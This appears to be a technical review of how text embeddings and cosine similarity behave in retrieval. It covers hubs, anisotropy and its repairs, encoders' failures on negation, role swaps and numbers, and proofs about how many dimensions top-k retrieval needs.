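Some hubs are bad data. The newsgroup collection contained 268 blank posts. In one encoder that Nielsen and Hansen examined, ten of these posts each appeared in more than 100 nearest-neighbor lists, and 252 appeared in none. The blank posts probably have identical vectors, so the software may have kept listing the same ten.

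*HypRAG* (2026), a paper on encoders for curved spaces, reports a more extreme case, in which one pooling method left 97.45% of 100,000 passages outside the top ten for every one of 6,980 queries. Those queries have only 69,800 top-ten places between them, so at least 30% of the passages had to miss out, but about 2,550 passages filled all of the places. *GICDM* (2026) found hubs among images too. Even in the least affected case, 10% of the images appeared in no other image's list of five nearest neighbours.

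A common correction, CSLS, lowers the score of items that are close to many queries. *MINER* (2026) applies it to searches for images by text:

CSLS(t, i) = 2 s(t, i) − r(t) − r(i)

The score 2s − r(t) − r(i) corrects for hubs, which are images similar to many queries. Here s is the similarity of query t and image i, r(t) is the query's average similarity to its ten nearest images, and r(i) is the image's average similarity to its ten nearest queries. Suppose a hub has s = 0.80 and r(i) = 0.79, while the right image has s = 0.78 and r(i) = 0.65. Leaving out r(t), which is the same for both, the hub gets 1.60 − 0.79 = 0.81 and the right image gets 1.56 − 0.65 = 0.91, so the right image now ranks first. *MINER* computes r(i) from all the test queries at once, whereas a live search engine would need a stock of earlier queries.

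An item can also be popular because it is often the right answer. Nielsen and colleagues found that "the" and the comma are among the ten most likely next tokens in thousands of contexts. When Pythia's top prediction for one set of texts was such a hub, it was correct 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Those hubs reflect how often the tokens occur in text. When they compared the models' hidden states by distance instead, Nielsen and colleagues found harmful hubs.

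### When training leaves the cosine open

In some models, the data doesn't determine the cosine between two items. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this for a simple kind of recommender system in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* The system learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts how much a user will like an item from the dot product of their vectors.

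Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (2, 1). The predicted scores are 3 and 1, and the films have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the films' first number by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 moves the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the films' cosine is now 8/10 = 0.8. Dividing the films' original first number by 3 instead, and multiplying the user's by 3, gives a cosine of −0.8. All three versions fit the data equally well, so we can't tell from the predictions whether the films are alike, unrelated or opposed.

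Training usually includes a penalty for large numbers to help prevent overfitting, and the form of that penalty determines whether this stretching is possible. One common form penalises only the product of the two factors that the model learns. Stretching one factor and shrinking the other leaves that product unchanged, so the cosines are arbitrary. In the most extreme case that Steck and colleagues describe, the cosine between any two different items is 0, although the predictions are unchanged.

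Another version penalises the user vectors and item vectors separately. In the film example, the stretch raises the sum of the squares of the first numbers from 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 to 9 + 9 + 4/9 ≈ 18.4, so the penalty fixes the scale and the cosines are unique. They still may not be the best measure of likeness, since the penalty has nothing to do with meaning. Steck and colleagues also cite evidence that the version with arbitrary cosines predicts better on new data, so accurate predictions don't guarantee useful similarities.

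Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but they proved their result only for linear models. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem disappears if training itself uses vectors of length 1, as CLIP's contrastive loss does. In the film example, the stretch lowers the cosine between the user and the first film from 0.95 to 0.79. A loss computed from cosines would change, so training could no longer treat the two versions as equal. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed their directions.

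The reply is convincing for most modern text encoders, but the warning still applies to recommender systems and to language models' hidden states. The reply also overstates what scores from encoders trained this way reflect, which is whatever relation the training pairs had and not necessarily "genuine semantic relationships". Nor does the contrastive loss determine the overall level of the scores, as with CLIP's modality gap. Because the loss divides the differences between cosines by the temperature, a difference of 0.05 at a temperature of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 0.25 at 0.05. Two encoders can therefore separate the same texts equally well with scores in very different ranges.

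### Repairing the space or replacing the cosine

The simplest repair is centring, which subtracts the mean vector from every embedding. If q is a query, d a document and μ the mean, then

(q − μ) · (d − μ) = q · d − μ · d + terms that are the same for every document

Apart from its effect on vector lengths, centring changes the ranking only when some documents lie closer to the mean than others. It lowers the scores of the closer documents, which include the hubs.

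Ren and colleagues tested a method similar to centring. It removes each embedding's component along the mean direction, then scales the rest to length 1. On classification tasks, it clearly helped 29 of 38 encoders and clearly harmed none. On search, it helped 22 and harmed four, and one family of encoders accounted for much of the gain. The benefits were small. In e5-large-instruct, where pairs of random sentences have an average cosine of 0.72, the average score over all tasks rose by 0.62 points out of 100. The team had added encoders with long mean vectors to the sample after noticing that these benefited most, so 29 out of 38 overstates how often the method helps.

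Whitening goes further and rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. Ren and colleagues tried it on five encoders, and all five scored worse, by 0.64 to 5.18 points, with e5-large-instruct losing the most. This is probably because whitening amplifies the directions with the least variation, which may contain mostly noise. It also removes correlations that may carry meaning. Kozlowski and colleagues saw a similar loss when they removed the correlations between directions such as "soft" and "kind".

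Centring may not be enough for hidden states with rogue dimensions. A dimension that ranges from −100 to 100 dominates the cosine even if its mean is zero. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring failed for this reason in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Standardising worked best in their tests. It subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so no dimension outweighs the others.

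Software can also keep the vectors and replace the cosine. A rank-based measure compares the order of the numbers within each vector instead of their sizes. The vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.9996 because the first number is so much larger than the rest. Their numbers rank (4, 1, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 2, 1) from smallest to largest, and the correlation between these ranks is only 0.2. Measures that add up absolute differences also limit the effect of one huge number, because they don't square it.

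Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures, including cosine, on 19 encoders and seven collections of sentence pairs. The encoders ranged from small text encoders to language models with seven billion parameters. Parupudi scored each measure by the rank correlation between its similarities and the human labels, where 1 is a perfect match, and counted an encoder as crowded if a single dimension held more than 1% of the total variance.

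| Result | Nine crowded encoders | Ten well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Gain from the best other measure | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Cosine after removing the ten directions with the most variance | 0.417 | about 0.014 lower |

The rank-based measure alone gained 0.053 on the crowded encoders, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best of many measures. GPT-2 was the worst case. One dimension held 41% of its variance, the average cosine between random sentences was 0.996, and another measure beat cosine by 0.148.

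Removing the ten dominant directions eliminated 87% of the other measures' advantage over cosine on crowded encoders, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. This is good evidence that the dominant directions cause cosine's disadvantage on those encoders. However, removing them also removes any useful information they contain, and on the well-spread encoders that loss made cosine perform slightly worse.

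Most of the crowded encoders were plain language models, and most of the well-spread ones had contrastive training. E5-Mistral, however, was crowded despite contrastive training, and measures other than cosine helped it. Those measures didn't help multilingual BERT, which was well spread without contrastive training. Even with another measure or with directions removed, the crowded encoders scored far below the well-spread ones on average, so contrastive training is usually a better remedy than either.

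Cosine ignores a vector's length. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) points out that length can indicate how informative a word is or how confident a model is. But restoring length does not solve the problem. The plain dot product, which uses length directly, was the worst measure in Parupudi's comparison, scoring 0.082 below cosine.

### Measures of crowding can disagree

These repairs help mainly in crowded spaces, so a developer needs to measure the crowding first. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) reports two measures for the static token tables of six recent language models.

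| Model | Average cosine of token pairs | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Excluding SmolLM2, Shravan calls GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, based on the length of the mean vector. But token vectors in these tables don't have length 1. Multiplying every vector by ten would make the mean ten times as long without changing any cosine, so GPT-OSS's mean may have a length of 21.99 mostly because its token vectors are long. By average cosine, only SmolLM2 is strongly crowded. The other five models average 0.01 to 0.13, in the same range as word2vec and GloVe in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests. None of these numbers describes the models' later layers, where the older models had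 the most crowding.

Even centred vectors can have unwanted neighbours. Shravan subtracted the mean before searching the tables, and the nearest neighbours of "run" were still mostly the same word with different capitalisation, spacing or punctuation, while "running" and "runner" were not among the top five.

### Crowding can be useful

Uneven variation can be useful. If a collection contains texts about banking and texts about rivers, much of the variation may lie along the line between the two groups. That makes the space anisotropic but also makes the groups easy to separate. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 argument by Mickus and colleagues that perfectly even spaces don't always suit clusters or linear classifiers. It also cites work by Rudman and Eickhoff in which training could benefit from keeping or increasing anisotropy.

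Bernas and colleagues looked for the cause of the crowding in the training process. At several stages, they identified a few directions along which the hidden states varied, then measured how much of the training adjustment was along them. These directions received more of the adjustment than the same number of comparison directions. Training thus seems to strengthen a small set of directions the model already uses, which may help it generalise by reducing the number of dimensions it has to work with. The experiment didn't test whether a less crowded model would perform worse.

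The results on repairs fit this view. An encoder can rank well even when its embeddings share a strong common component, and completely flattening the space makes good encoders worse. Wide variation along a few directions does more harm when it is unrelated to the comparison.

### What a score of 0.8 means

A cosine of 0.8 means that two vectors are about 37 degrees apart, but how unusual that is depends on the encoder. If every text had the same amount of the shared component, removing it would turn a cosine c into (c − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average cosine of random pairs. A score of 0.8 would become 0.79 in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is still a close match, but 0.28 in e5-large-instruct, which is a weak resemblance.

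A cosine score of 0.8 doesn't mean that two texts are 80% alike or have an 80% chance of matching, and it doesn't show in what way they are alike.

A cosine threshold that works for one encoder can accept almost everything or almost nothing with another, even if both rank the texts equally well. Developers therefore have to set the threshold again when they change encoders, unless the new encoder was built to return the same vectors as its predecessor, as Nemotron 3.5 Embed does for text. Random pairs from the collection show how unrelated texts score, but only labelled pairs show which scores correspond to real matches.

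Software can use labelled pairs to learn a curve that converts scores into estimates of how likely a match is. In Parupudi's tests, fitting such a curve reduced the differences in calibration error between measures by a factor of about twenty. The curve keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't correct a wrong ranking, and it may not hold for texts unlike the labelled ones. The threshold of 0.8 in the BERT study was the best overall for its training examples, but it missed many matches among the most common words.

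## Differences of meaning that similarity scores miss

Centring and calibration change the spread of an encoder's scores, but neither helps much when the encoder puts two texts with opposite meanings at almost the same point. A writer can reverse or substantially change a text's meaning by adding "not", replacing "withhold" with "administer", swapping the dog and the man in "the dog bit the man", or changing a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams. These edits preserve the topic and nearly all the words, which are most of what an encoder needs to match its training pairs.

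### Why training leaves the two versions close

Antonyms such as "happy" and "sad" tend to have similar static vectors because they occur in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a 2016 remedy called counter-fitting, which uses supplied lists of antonyms and synonyms to adjust finished word vectors, moving antonyms apart and synonyms closer together. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) cites a later report that the problem persists in encoders with contrastive training.

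A word's vector can encode the difference between synonyms and antonyms even when cosine similarity doesn't show it. Diera and Scherp found that in Pythia, cosine similarity separated the two slightly in the static embedding table and not at all in later layers. A linear probe could still recognise antonyms, almost perfectly in a Llama model. The tests differed somewhat, because the probes used words inside a prompt and the cosine comparisons used words on their own.

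Training pairs have a similar effect on whole texts. The question "Is this drug safe for children?" matches both a passage that answers yes and one that answers no. Training on such pairs pulls both passages towards the question and so towards each other. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* that the contrastive loss separates different content, but a statement and its negation have nearly the same content. Hard negatives help only if they include such negations.

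Contrastive training also does little to make a model encode who did what to whom. A batch rarely contains both "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", so the words alone are enough to match either sentence with its partner. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) checks whether a model encodes these roles anyway by comparing "The lawyer saved the author" with the passive "the author was saved by the lawyer" and the reversed "the author saved the lawyer". If the vectors captured the roles, the passive version should be closer to the original, even though the reversed version has the same words and grammar as the original.

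A single "not" is a small part of a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from an encoder called SONAR, using a sentence of more than forty words about research grants. Two versions of the sentence, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available", had a cosine of 0.96. After one of them was negated, the cosine was 0.98.

### NevIR and the rule of two queries

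The standard test of negation in search is NevIR, by Orion Weller and colleagues. Each item has two passages that differ mainly by a negation, and two queries, each matching a different passage. A system gets credit only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries. Random guessing would earn credit 25% of the time (½ × ½).

An encoder that ignored the negation would rank the same passage first for both queries. It would get one query right and the other wrong, scoring 50% on individual queries but 0% on pairs. A score below 25% therefore means that the encoder tends to give the same answer to both queries, not that it ranks the wrong passage first more often than the right one.

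When van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests with newer systems in *Reproducing NevIR*, they got these results:

| Kind of system | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Single-vector encoders | 6.5% | 39.0% |
| Cross-encoders, which process query and passage together | 24.9% | 65.2% |
| Language models prompted to rank the passages | 11.4% | 77.3% |

People score 100% on this negation test. GritLM-7B, at 39.0%, was the only encoder to score above chance, and OpenAI's larger embedding model scored 22.6%. The best language model was OpenAI's o3-mini. All these systems date from early 2025 or before, so newer language models may well do better. Avoiding some of the remaining errors took more than an understanding of negation. In one case, the model had to know whether an "informal exhibition" counts as an officially organised event.

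### How a reranker works

The last two rows of the table are rerankers. A cross-encoder takes the query and one passage as a single sequence and returns one score for the pair. Its attention heads can connect "not" in the query with "locked" in the passage, and later layers can use that combination. A language model can also rerank passages when prompted to grade each one or to list several in order of relevance.

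Suppose an embedding has three dimensions, which stand for topic, affirmation or denial, and wording. A query for a passage that denies a claim is at (10, −1, 3). The right passage is at (10, −1, 0), and a wrong passage, which affirms the claim in wording closer to the query's, is at (10, 1, 3). Cosine similarity with the query is 0.96 for the right passage and 0.98 for the wrong one. Cosine adds up the agreement across all dimensions, so a match in wording can outweigh a mismatch between affirmation and denial. A reranker can learn to treat that mismatch as decisive.

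A reranker has to process every passage again for each new query, so search engines use embeddings to find a short list and rerank only that. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, tested this approach on 2,736 NevIR queries. Their first stage combined two encoders with keyword search over about 2,000 passages, and its top 20 contained both passages of the pair for 96% of the queries. It ranked the right passage higher for 52.3% of the queries but got both queries right for only 10.8% of the pairs, as an engine that mostly ignores the negation would. Reranking the top 20 with BGE, a small cross-encoder, raised the share of pairs with both queries right to 43.4%. Reranking with Qwen3-14B, a language model from Alibaba, raised it to 59.0%.

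On one graphics card, BGE scored 55,502 query-passage pairs in about six minutes. Qwen, which writes out its reasoning before each grade, took about six and a half hours to grade the short lists. The workloads differed, so these times give only a rough comparison of speed.

A model can miss the difference even when it processes both texts together. Qwen graded each passage from 0 to 4, and for 27% of the queries it gave both passages in the pair the same grade, usually a 4, which means that the passage explicitly meets every condition. The first-stage order then broke the tie and was right 49% of the time. When Qwen gave the two passages different grades within the short list, it was right 92% of the time.

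### Do embeddings ignore negation?

Low scores on NevIR seem to support the common claim that embeddings ignore negation. Michail, Psychias and colleagues tested this more directly in *ALEE* (2026). Their software turns an English sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one thing in the graph and writes out the altered sentence. For example, "The doctor believes the treatment works" becomes "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The encoder has to place a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages for 17 encoders on three collections of translated texts.

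| Edit | 200 languages | 61 languages | 275 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Antonym | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Role swap | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Broader term, such as "bird" for "penguin" | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Negation was the easiest edit in all three collections, though by only about one point in the second. But for LaBSE, an encoder made for matching translations, role swaps were slightly easier than negation in two collections. A larger encoder did not always score higher. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.80 over the three collections, while the much smaller LaBSE averaged 0.88.

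The test is easier than NevIR because the translation agrees with the original in every detail, so anything odd in the altered version helps a model reject it. Role swaps are sometimes very odd, such as one that turned a sentence about tidal forces into one about effects that "the tide looks at". Michail and colleagues judged at least 96% of a sample grammatical, so clumsy wording probably explains only some of the successes. Accuracy fell by about 16% when the test used paragraphs instead of single sentences, even though only one sentence in each paragraph had changed.

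An explicit "not" in a short text usually does change the vector a modern encoder produces, so the older claim that encoders ignore negation is too strong. But the change may be too small, or in the wrong direction, to determine what a search returns. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the change in image-text encoders like CLIP. Adding "not" to the name of a thing moved its vector by 31% of the vector's length, in much the same direction for different things (an average cosine of 0.62). But photographs with and without the thing hardly differed along that direction, so the negation in the text vector did little to tell them apart.

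*NSFL* (2026) exploits such a shift on NevIR by exaggerating it. If S is the similarity score, q₁ the plain query, q₂ the negated one and d a passage, the corrected score is

2 S(q₂, d) − S(q₁, d)

Suppose the plain query scores 0.80 with the first passage and 0.75 with the second, and the negated query scores 0.79 and 0.77. The first passage ranks first for both queries. The corrected scores for the negated query are 0.78 and 0.79, so the second passage now correctly ranks first. The correction raised the share of pairs with both queries right by 19% to 25%, so the original scores contained a usable signal. However, a live search engine receives only one query and would have to write the plain version itself.

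Test results also depend on the choice of examples, because a reversal usually changes a word or two while a paraphrase replaces most of the words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) compared the two using nine encoder set-ups on two tasks. In 13 of the 18 combinations, every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every paraphrase did. Frias then compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words. The two best encoders separated these with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, but the encoder from a real product that Frias audited was still at chance. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) used a simpler control, inserting either "not" or an article such as "the". On short Dutch phrases, "not" moved one Dutch encoder's vectors much further than an article did, but the older FastText model showed the opposite. Many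 of the altered phrases were ungrammatical.

Matching the wording tests the encoder more fairly, but a product has to handle the texts people actually write. The product in Frias's audit was meant to warn when rewriting changed an instruction's meaning. Its threshold for a warning was a cosine similarity below 0.60, and it missed all 56 changes of meaning. One replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Changes from "must" to "should" and changes of quantity were harder to detect than negation. The study is small, with ten pairs per condition and labels from one person, but sample size is unlikely to explain why the product missed every change.

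### Numbers

Embeddings are particularly weak at distinguishing numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests encoders on 1,000 financial questions, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" The encoder had to place each question closer to a correct answer, such as "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake", than to the same sentence with 5%. Across 13 encoders and 18 ways of writing the numbers, average accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 0.56, and older encoders averaged 0.51. Extra training on financial text didn't clearly help.

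Accuracy varied with the format of the numbers, averaging 0.62 for numbers like 0.8 and no better than guessing for four-digit numbers. Tokenizers may be partly responsible, since they can split "1,100" into "1", a comma and "100", but spelling the numbers out as words helped most encoders only slightly. The surrounding sentence seems to matter too. When Deng and colleagues put each number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder, sentences with neighbouring numbers had cosine similarities close to 1, while the bare numbers were easier to tell apart. Most encoders also did better when the question was just "Which number is above 200?"

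An encoder needs to do more than record the number to pass the test. The values 220 and 180 are equally far from 200, so even an encoder that placed numbers perfectly along a scale couldn't use distance to choose between them. It would also have to move the question's vector towards larger numbers because of the word "above". Low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the numbers are missing from the vectors. The encoders did much better on "above" questions than on "below" questions, which may mean only that they tended to pick the larger number.

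### What targeted training gains and costs

Negation takes many forms, which complicates the obvious remedy of training on examples of it. The taxonomy by Petcu and colleagues includes plain "not", exclusions such as "besides", affixes such as "un-", words with a negative meaning such as "refuse" or "lack", and pairs of antonyms. They sorted the 225 pairs in NevIR's validation set and found 79 with a plain negation, 54 with an affix and 44 with a negative word. Models did better on plain negations than on affixes or negative words, which may be one reason encoders look better on *ALEE* than on NevIR.

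Learning to handle one form of negation doesn't necessarily help with another. Van den Elsen and colleagues used a second benchmark, ExcluIR, which has queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Training a single-vector encoder on NevIR didn't improve its score on ExcluIR, and training it on ExcluIR didn't improve its score on NevIR. Of the four kinds of model they trained, only the cross-encoder transferred what it learned from one benchmark to the other.

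The training can also make ordinary search worse. Petcu and colleagues trained the encoder MultiQA and the language model Mistral-7B, used as a reranker, on NevIR and on 2,114 synthetic examples covering the whole taxonomy. They measured ordinary search on MS MARCO, where a score of 1 means that a relevant passage always comes first.

| Model and training data | NevIR pairs solved after 1, 6 and 20 passes | MS MARCO score after 1, 6 and 20 passes |
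|---|---|---|
| MultiQA, NevIR | 12%, 51%, 52% | 0.35, 0.17, 0.06 |
| MultiQA, synthetic | 34%, 38%, 40% | 0.33, 0.07, 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B, NevIR | 70%, 78%, 78% | 0.53, 0.58, 0.60 |

By the end of training, the encoder trained on NevIR solved half the pairs but was almost useless for search. Van den Elsen and colleagues saw the same drop in search performance and noticed that their encoder had stopped matching exact terms, so a query about one well-known person returned pages about others. Choosing the version with the best average score on NevIR and MS MARCO raised its MS MARCO score from 0.06 to 0.20 and lowered its NevIR score by only about one point. One pass over the synthetic data looks like a better compromise, though its labels are noisy. People solved only about 66% of the synthetic pairs.

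Bian and colleagues trained a simple ranker only on pairs made up of the right passage and its twin. It ranked the right passage above its twin more often than the original search did (56.6% against 52.3%), but the right passage's average position fell from 4th to 92nd. A test that compares only the two passages in each pair would miss this drop.

In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained models on a different task, predicting from one Wikipedia sentence whether the next contains a negation. Affixal negations such as "unable" were usually the most useful. Training on them raised RoBERTa's accuracy on questions about negated statements from 54.1% to 68.0%, while training on single words such as "not" raised it to 65.2%. But similar training on sentences without negations raised it to 63.9%, so learning about negation explains only part of the gain. The affixal training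 also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on a logical inference test by 2.7 points. A small Llama model improved from 43.1% to 50.6% on a version of NevIR that scores one query at a time, but that is only the level of guessing. The study mostly tested how models answer questions, so it is weak evidence on whether this training would improve a search engine's embeddings.

For a query that excludes something, *E-SENS* (2026) leaves the encoder unchanged and lowers the scores of documents that match the excluded part. In a search for Dutch flowers other than tulips, pages about tulips would score lower. This also works with a commercial encoder that the developer can't retrain, but the software has to identify the exclusion first.

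### When the difference should not count

A doctor who wants everything written about a drug's safety in children needs both the studies that found it safe and those that found it unsafe. For this search, an encoder should place both kinds of study close together. The first-stage search in Bian and colleagues' experiment solved few NevIR pairs, but it put both passages in the top ten for 93% of the queries, which is what the doctor needs. Fact-checkers also benefit from finding both kinds of passage. Differences in numbers can be unimportant too. Deng and colleagues mention a standard test of sorting research papers into subjects such as physics and computer science, where the numbers in an abstract hardly matter.

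Software that treats closeness as agreement can discard conflicting evidence. LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, includes a filter that removes documents as redundant when their cosine similarity with another document exceeds 0.95. In 20% to 90% of cases in Frias's tests, depending on the encoder, the filter dropped a document that disagreed with the one it kept. A doctor searching for evidence would then see only one side, with no sign that the other had been found.

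## How many distinctions one vector can hold

An encoder that separates every claim from its negation can still fail at search, because the number of dimensions may limit which sets of documents a search can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, argue that for any fixed number of dimensions, some sets of documents cannot be the top results for any query. Better training data would not remove such a limit.

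### Three documents on a line

In one dimension, every document and every query is a single number, and the score is their product. If three documents are at 1, 2 and 3, a positive query ranks them 3, 2, 1 and a negative query ranks them 1, 2, 3. No query can rank both outer documents above the middle one. Moving the documents doesn't help, because one of them is always in the middle.

A second dimension solves the problem for three documents. If they lie on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, a query at 60 degrees has a cosine of 0.5 with the first two and −1 with the third. Queries at 180 and 300 degrees do the same for the other two pairs.

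The problem returns with a fourth document on the circle. If we number the documents in order around the circle, the line from 1 to 3 crosses the line from 2 to 4. A query's dot product with the crossing point is a weighted average of its scores for 1 and 3, and also of its scores for 2 and 4. Documents 1 and 3 therefore can't both score higher than both 2 and 4.

### The relevance matrix and its sign-rank

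For larger cases, Weller and colleagues use a relevance matrix, a table with a row for each query and a column for each document. An entry is 1 if the document is relevant to the query and 0 if it isn't. Here is the matrix for all pairs of three documents, with the cosines from the circle in brackets.

| Query | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants 1 and 2 | 1 (0.5) | 1 (0.5) | 0 (−1) |
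| Wants 1 and 3 | 1 (0.5) | 0 (−1) | 1 (0.5) |
| Wants 2 and 3 | 0 (−1) | 1 (0.5) | 1 (0.5) |

The cosines are positive wherever the matrix has a 1 and negative wherever it has a 0. The sign-rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which dot products can produce this pattern of signs, which is 2 here. One dimension is not enough because every row of scores would be a multiple of the same three numbers, so any two rows would have either the same signs or exactly opposite ones.

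Weller and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions needed to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one is either the sign-rank of the relevance matrix or one less. The sign-rank of a large matrix is very hard to compute, so they used experiments to see how the number of dimensions needed grows.

### Vectors without an encoder

The first experiment used no language. It started with random vectors for the documents and for one query per pair of documents, then adjusted all of them directly on the test data with the InfoNCE loss. It added documents until the optimisation could no longer make every query retrieve its pair.

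| Dimensions | Number of documents at which it failed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 30 | 261 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fits these results closely. Extended to the sizes of real embeddings, it predicts failure at about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. Weller and colleagues conclude that even the largest embeddings can't represent every pair of documents in a web-scale collection. But the experiment stopped at 45 dimensions, so the prediction for 4,096 is for embeddings about 90 times as large as the largest tested.

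### Who likes apples?

The second experiment tests real encoders on a dataset called LIMIT. The dataset has 50,000 short documents, each listing fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?" Each query has exactly two correct answers. The answers all come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 people's documents.

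The table gives the percentage of right answers that each system placed in its top 2 or top 100. The first four systems are single-vector encoders.

| System | Top 2 of 50,000 | Top 100 of 50,000 | Top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| GritLM 7B | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Promptriever 8B | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several vectors per document) | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
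| BM25 (keyword search) | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

These encoders date from 2025 or earlier, but they were strong. Of the six that Weller and colleagues tested, Qwen3 Embedding had the best score on a standard search benchmark and the second-worst on LIMIT. Ordinary benchmarks test few of the possible combinations of relevant documents. QUEST, for example, has 325,000 documents and 20 relevant ones per query. That allows about 7 × 10⁹¹ different sets of results, of which QUEST tests 3,357.

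Training on similar questions about other items hardly helped. The best version of one encoder put 2.8% of the right answers in its top ten. Training the same encoder on the test questions themselves raised that to 98.4% with only 32 dimensions.

### Room for any set in 2k dimensions

Wang, Yin and colleagues replied in January 2026 with *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, which proves that the number of dimensions needed depends on k, the largest number of documents a query should return, and not on the size of the collection. For dot products, this number is between k − 1 and 2k, and cosine similarity needs at most one more dimension.

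*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) restates a 1985 result that explains why the bound does not depend on the size of the collection. If the relevance matrix is written with −1 in place of 0, its sign-rank is at most one more than the largest number of sign changes along any row. Each relevant document causes at most two changes, one before it and one after it, so a row with k relevant documents has at most 2k changes, however long the row is.

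Wang and colleagues place the documents along a curve. For pairs, document number t gets the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). The query (24, −22, 8, −1) then gives documents 1 to 5 the scores 9, 8, 9, 0 and −55, so documents 1 and 3 now both score higher than document 2. The query's entries are the coefficients of t through t⁴ in −(t − 1)²(t − 3)², which is zero at 1 and 3 and negative everywhere else. The same method works for any pair and any number of documents.

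These scores can be too close together, relative to their size, for a computer to distinguish. The query for documents 500 and 502 scores each of them at 63,001,000,000 and document 501 at 63,000,999,999. A standard 32-bit number is accurate to only about seven digits, so a computer using this format would record a tie. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that limited precision may make their bound unreachable in practice.

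### Asking for a gap between scores

To work on real data, a search needs a gap between the lowest score of a relevant document and the highest score of an irrelevant one. Otherwise, rounding or a small change in wording can reverse their order. Half of this gap is usually called the margin. *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval* (2020) had already linked margin to dimension for random compression of longer vectors. In its bound, halving a small margin requires about four times as many dimensions for the same reliability.

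The version of Weller and colleagues' paper published at ICLR 2026 replaces sign-rank with a gap in its main theorem. If all vectors have length 1 and every set of k out of n documents must win by a gap of at least g, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 2/g)

Here C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. Any two different sets of the same size each contain a document that the other lacks. The query for the first set has to score the first set's document higher than the second's by g, and the query for the second set has to do the opposite. The two query vectors must therefore be at least g apart, and only a limited number of vectors of length 1 fit into d dimensions at that spacing.

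With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, the formula gives at least 12 dimensions for pairs and 52 for sets of ten. With a billion documents it gives 17 and 81. Weller and colleagues also list 3,296 dimensions for sets of 1,000 out of a million, but no number of dimensions can provide a gap of 0.2 for sets that large. The ICML 2026 version of Wang and colleagues' paper shows that the gap can never exceed

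n / √(k(n − 1)(n − k))

For the three documents on the circle, this gives 3 / √(2 × 2 × 1) = 1.5, exactly the gap between the cosines of 0.5 and −1. In a large collection, the ceiling is close to 1/√k, or about 0.1 for 100 relevant documents and 0.03 for 1,000. Two unrelated vectors in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine about 0.03 away from zero, so a query with 1,000 relevant documents leaves little room for error.

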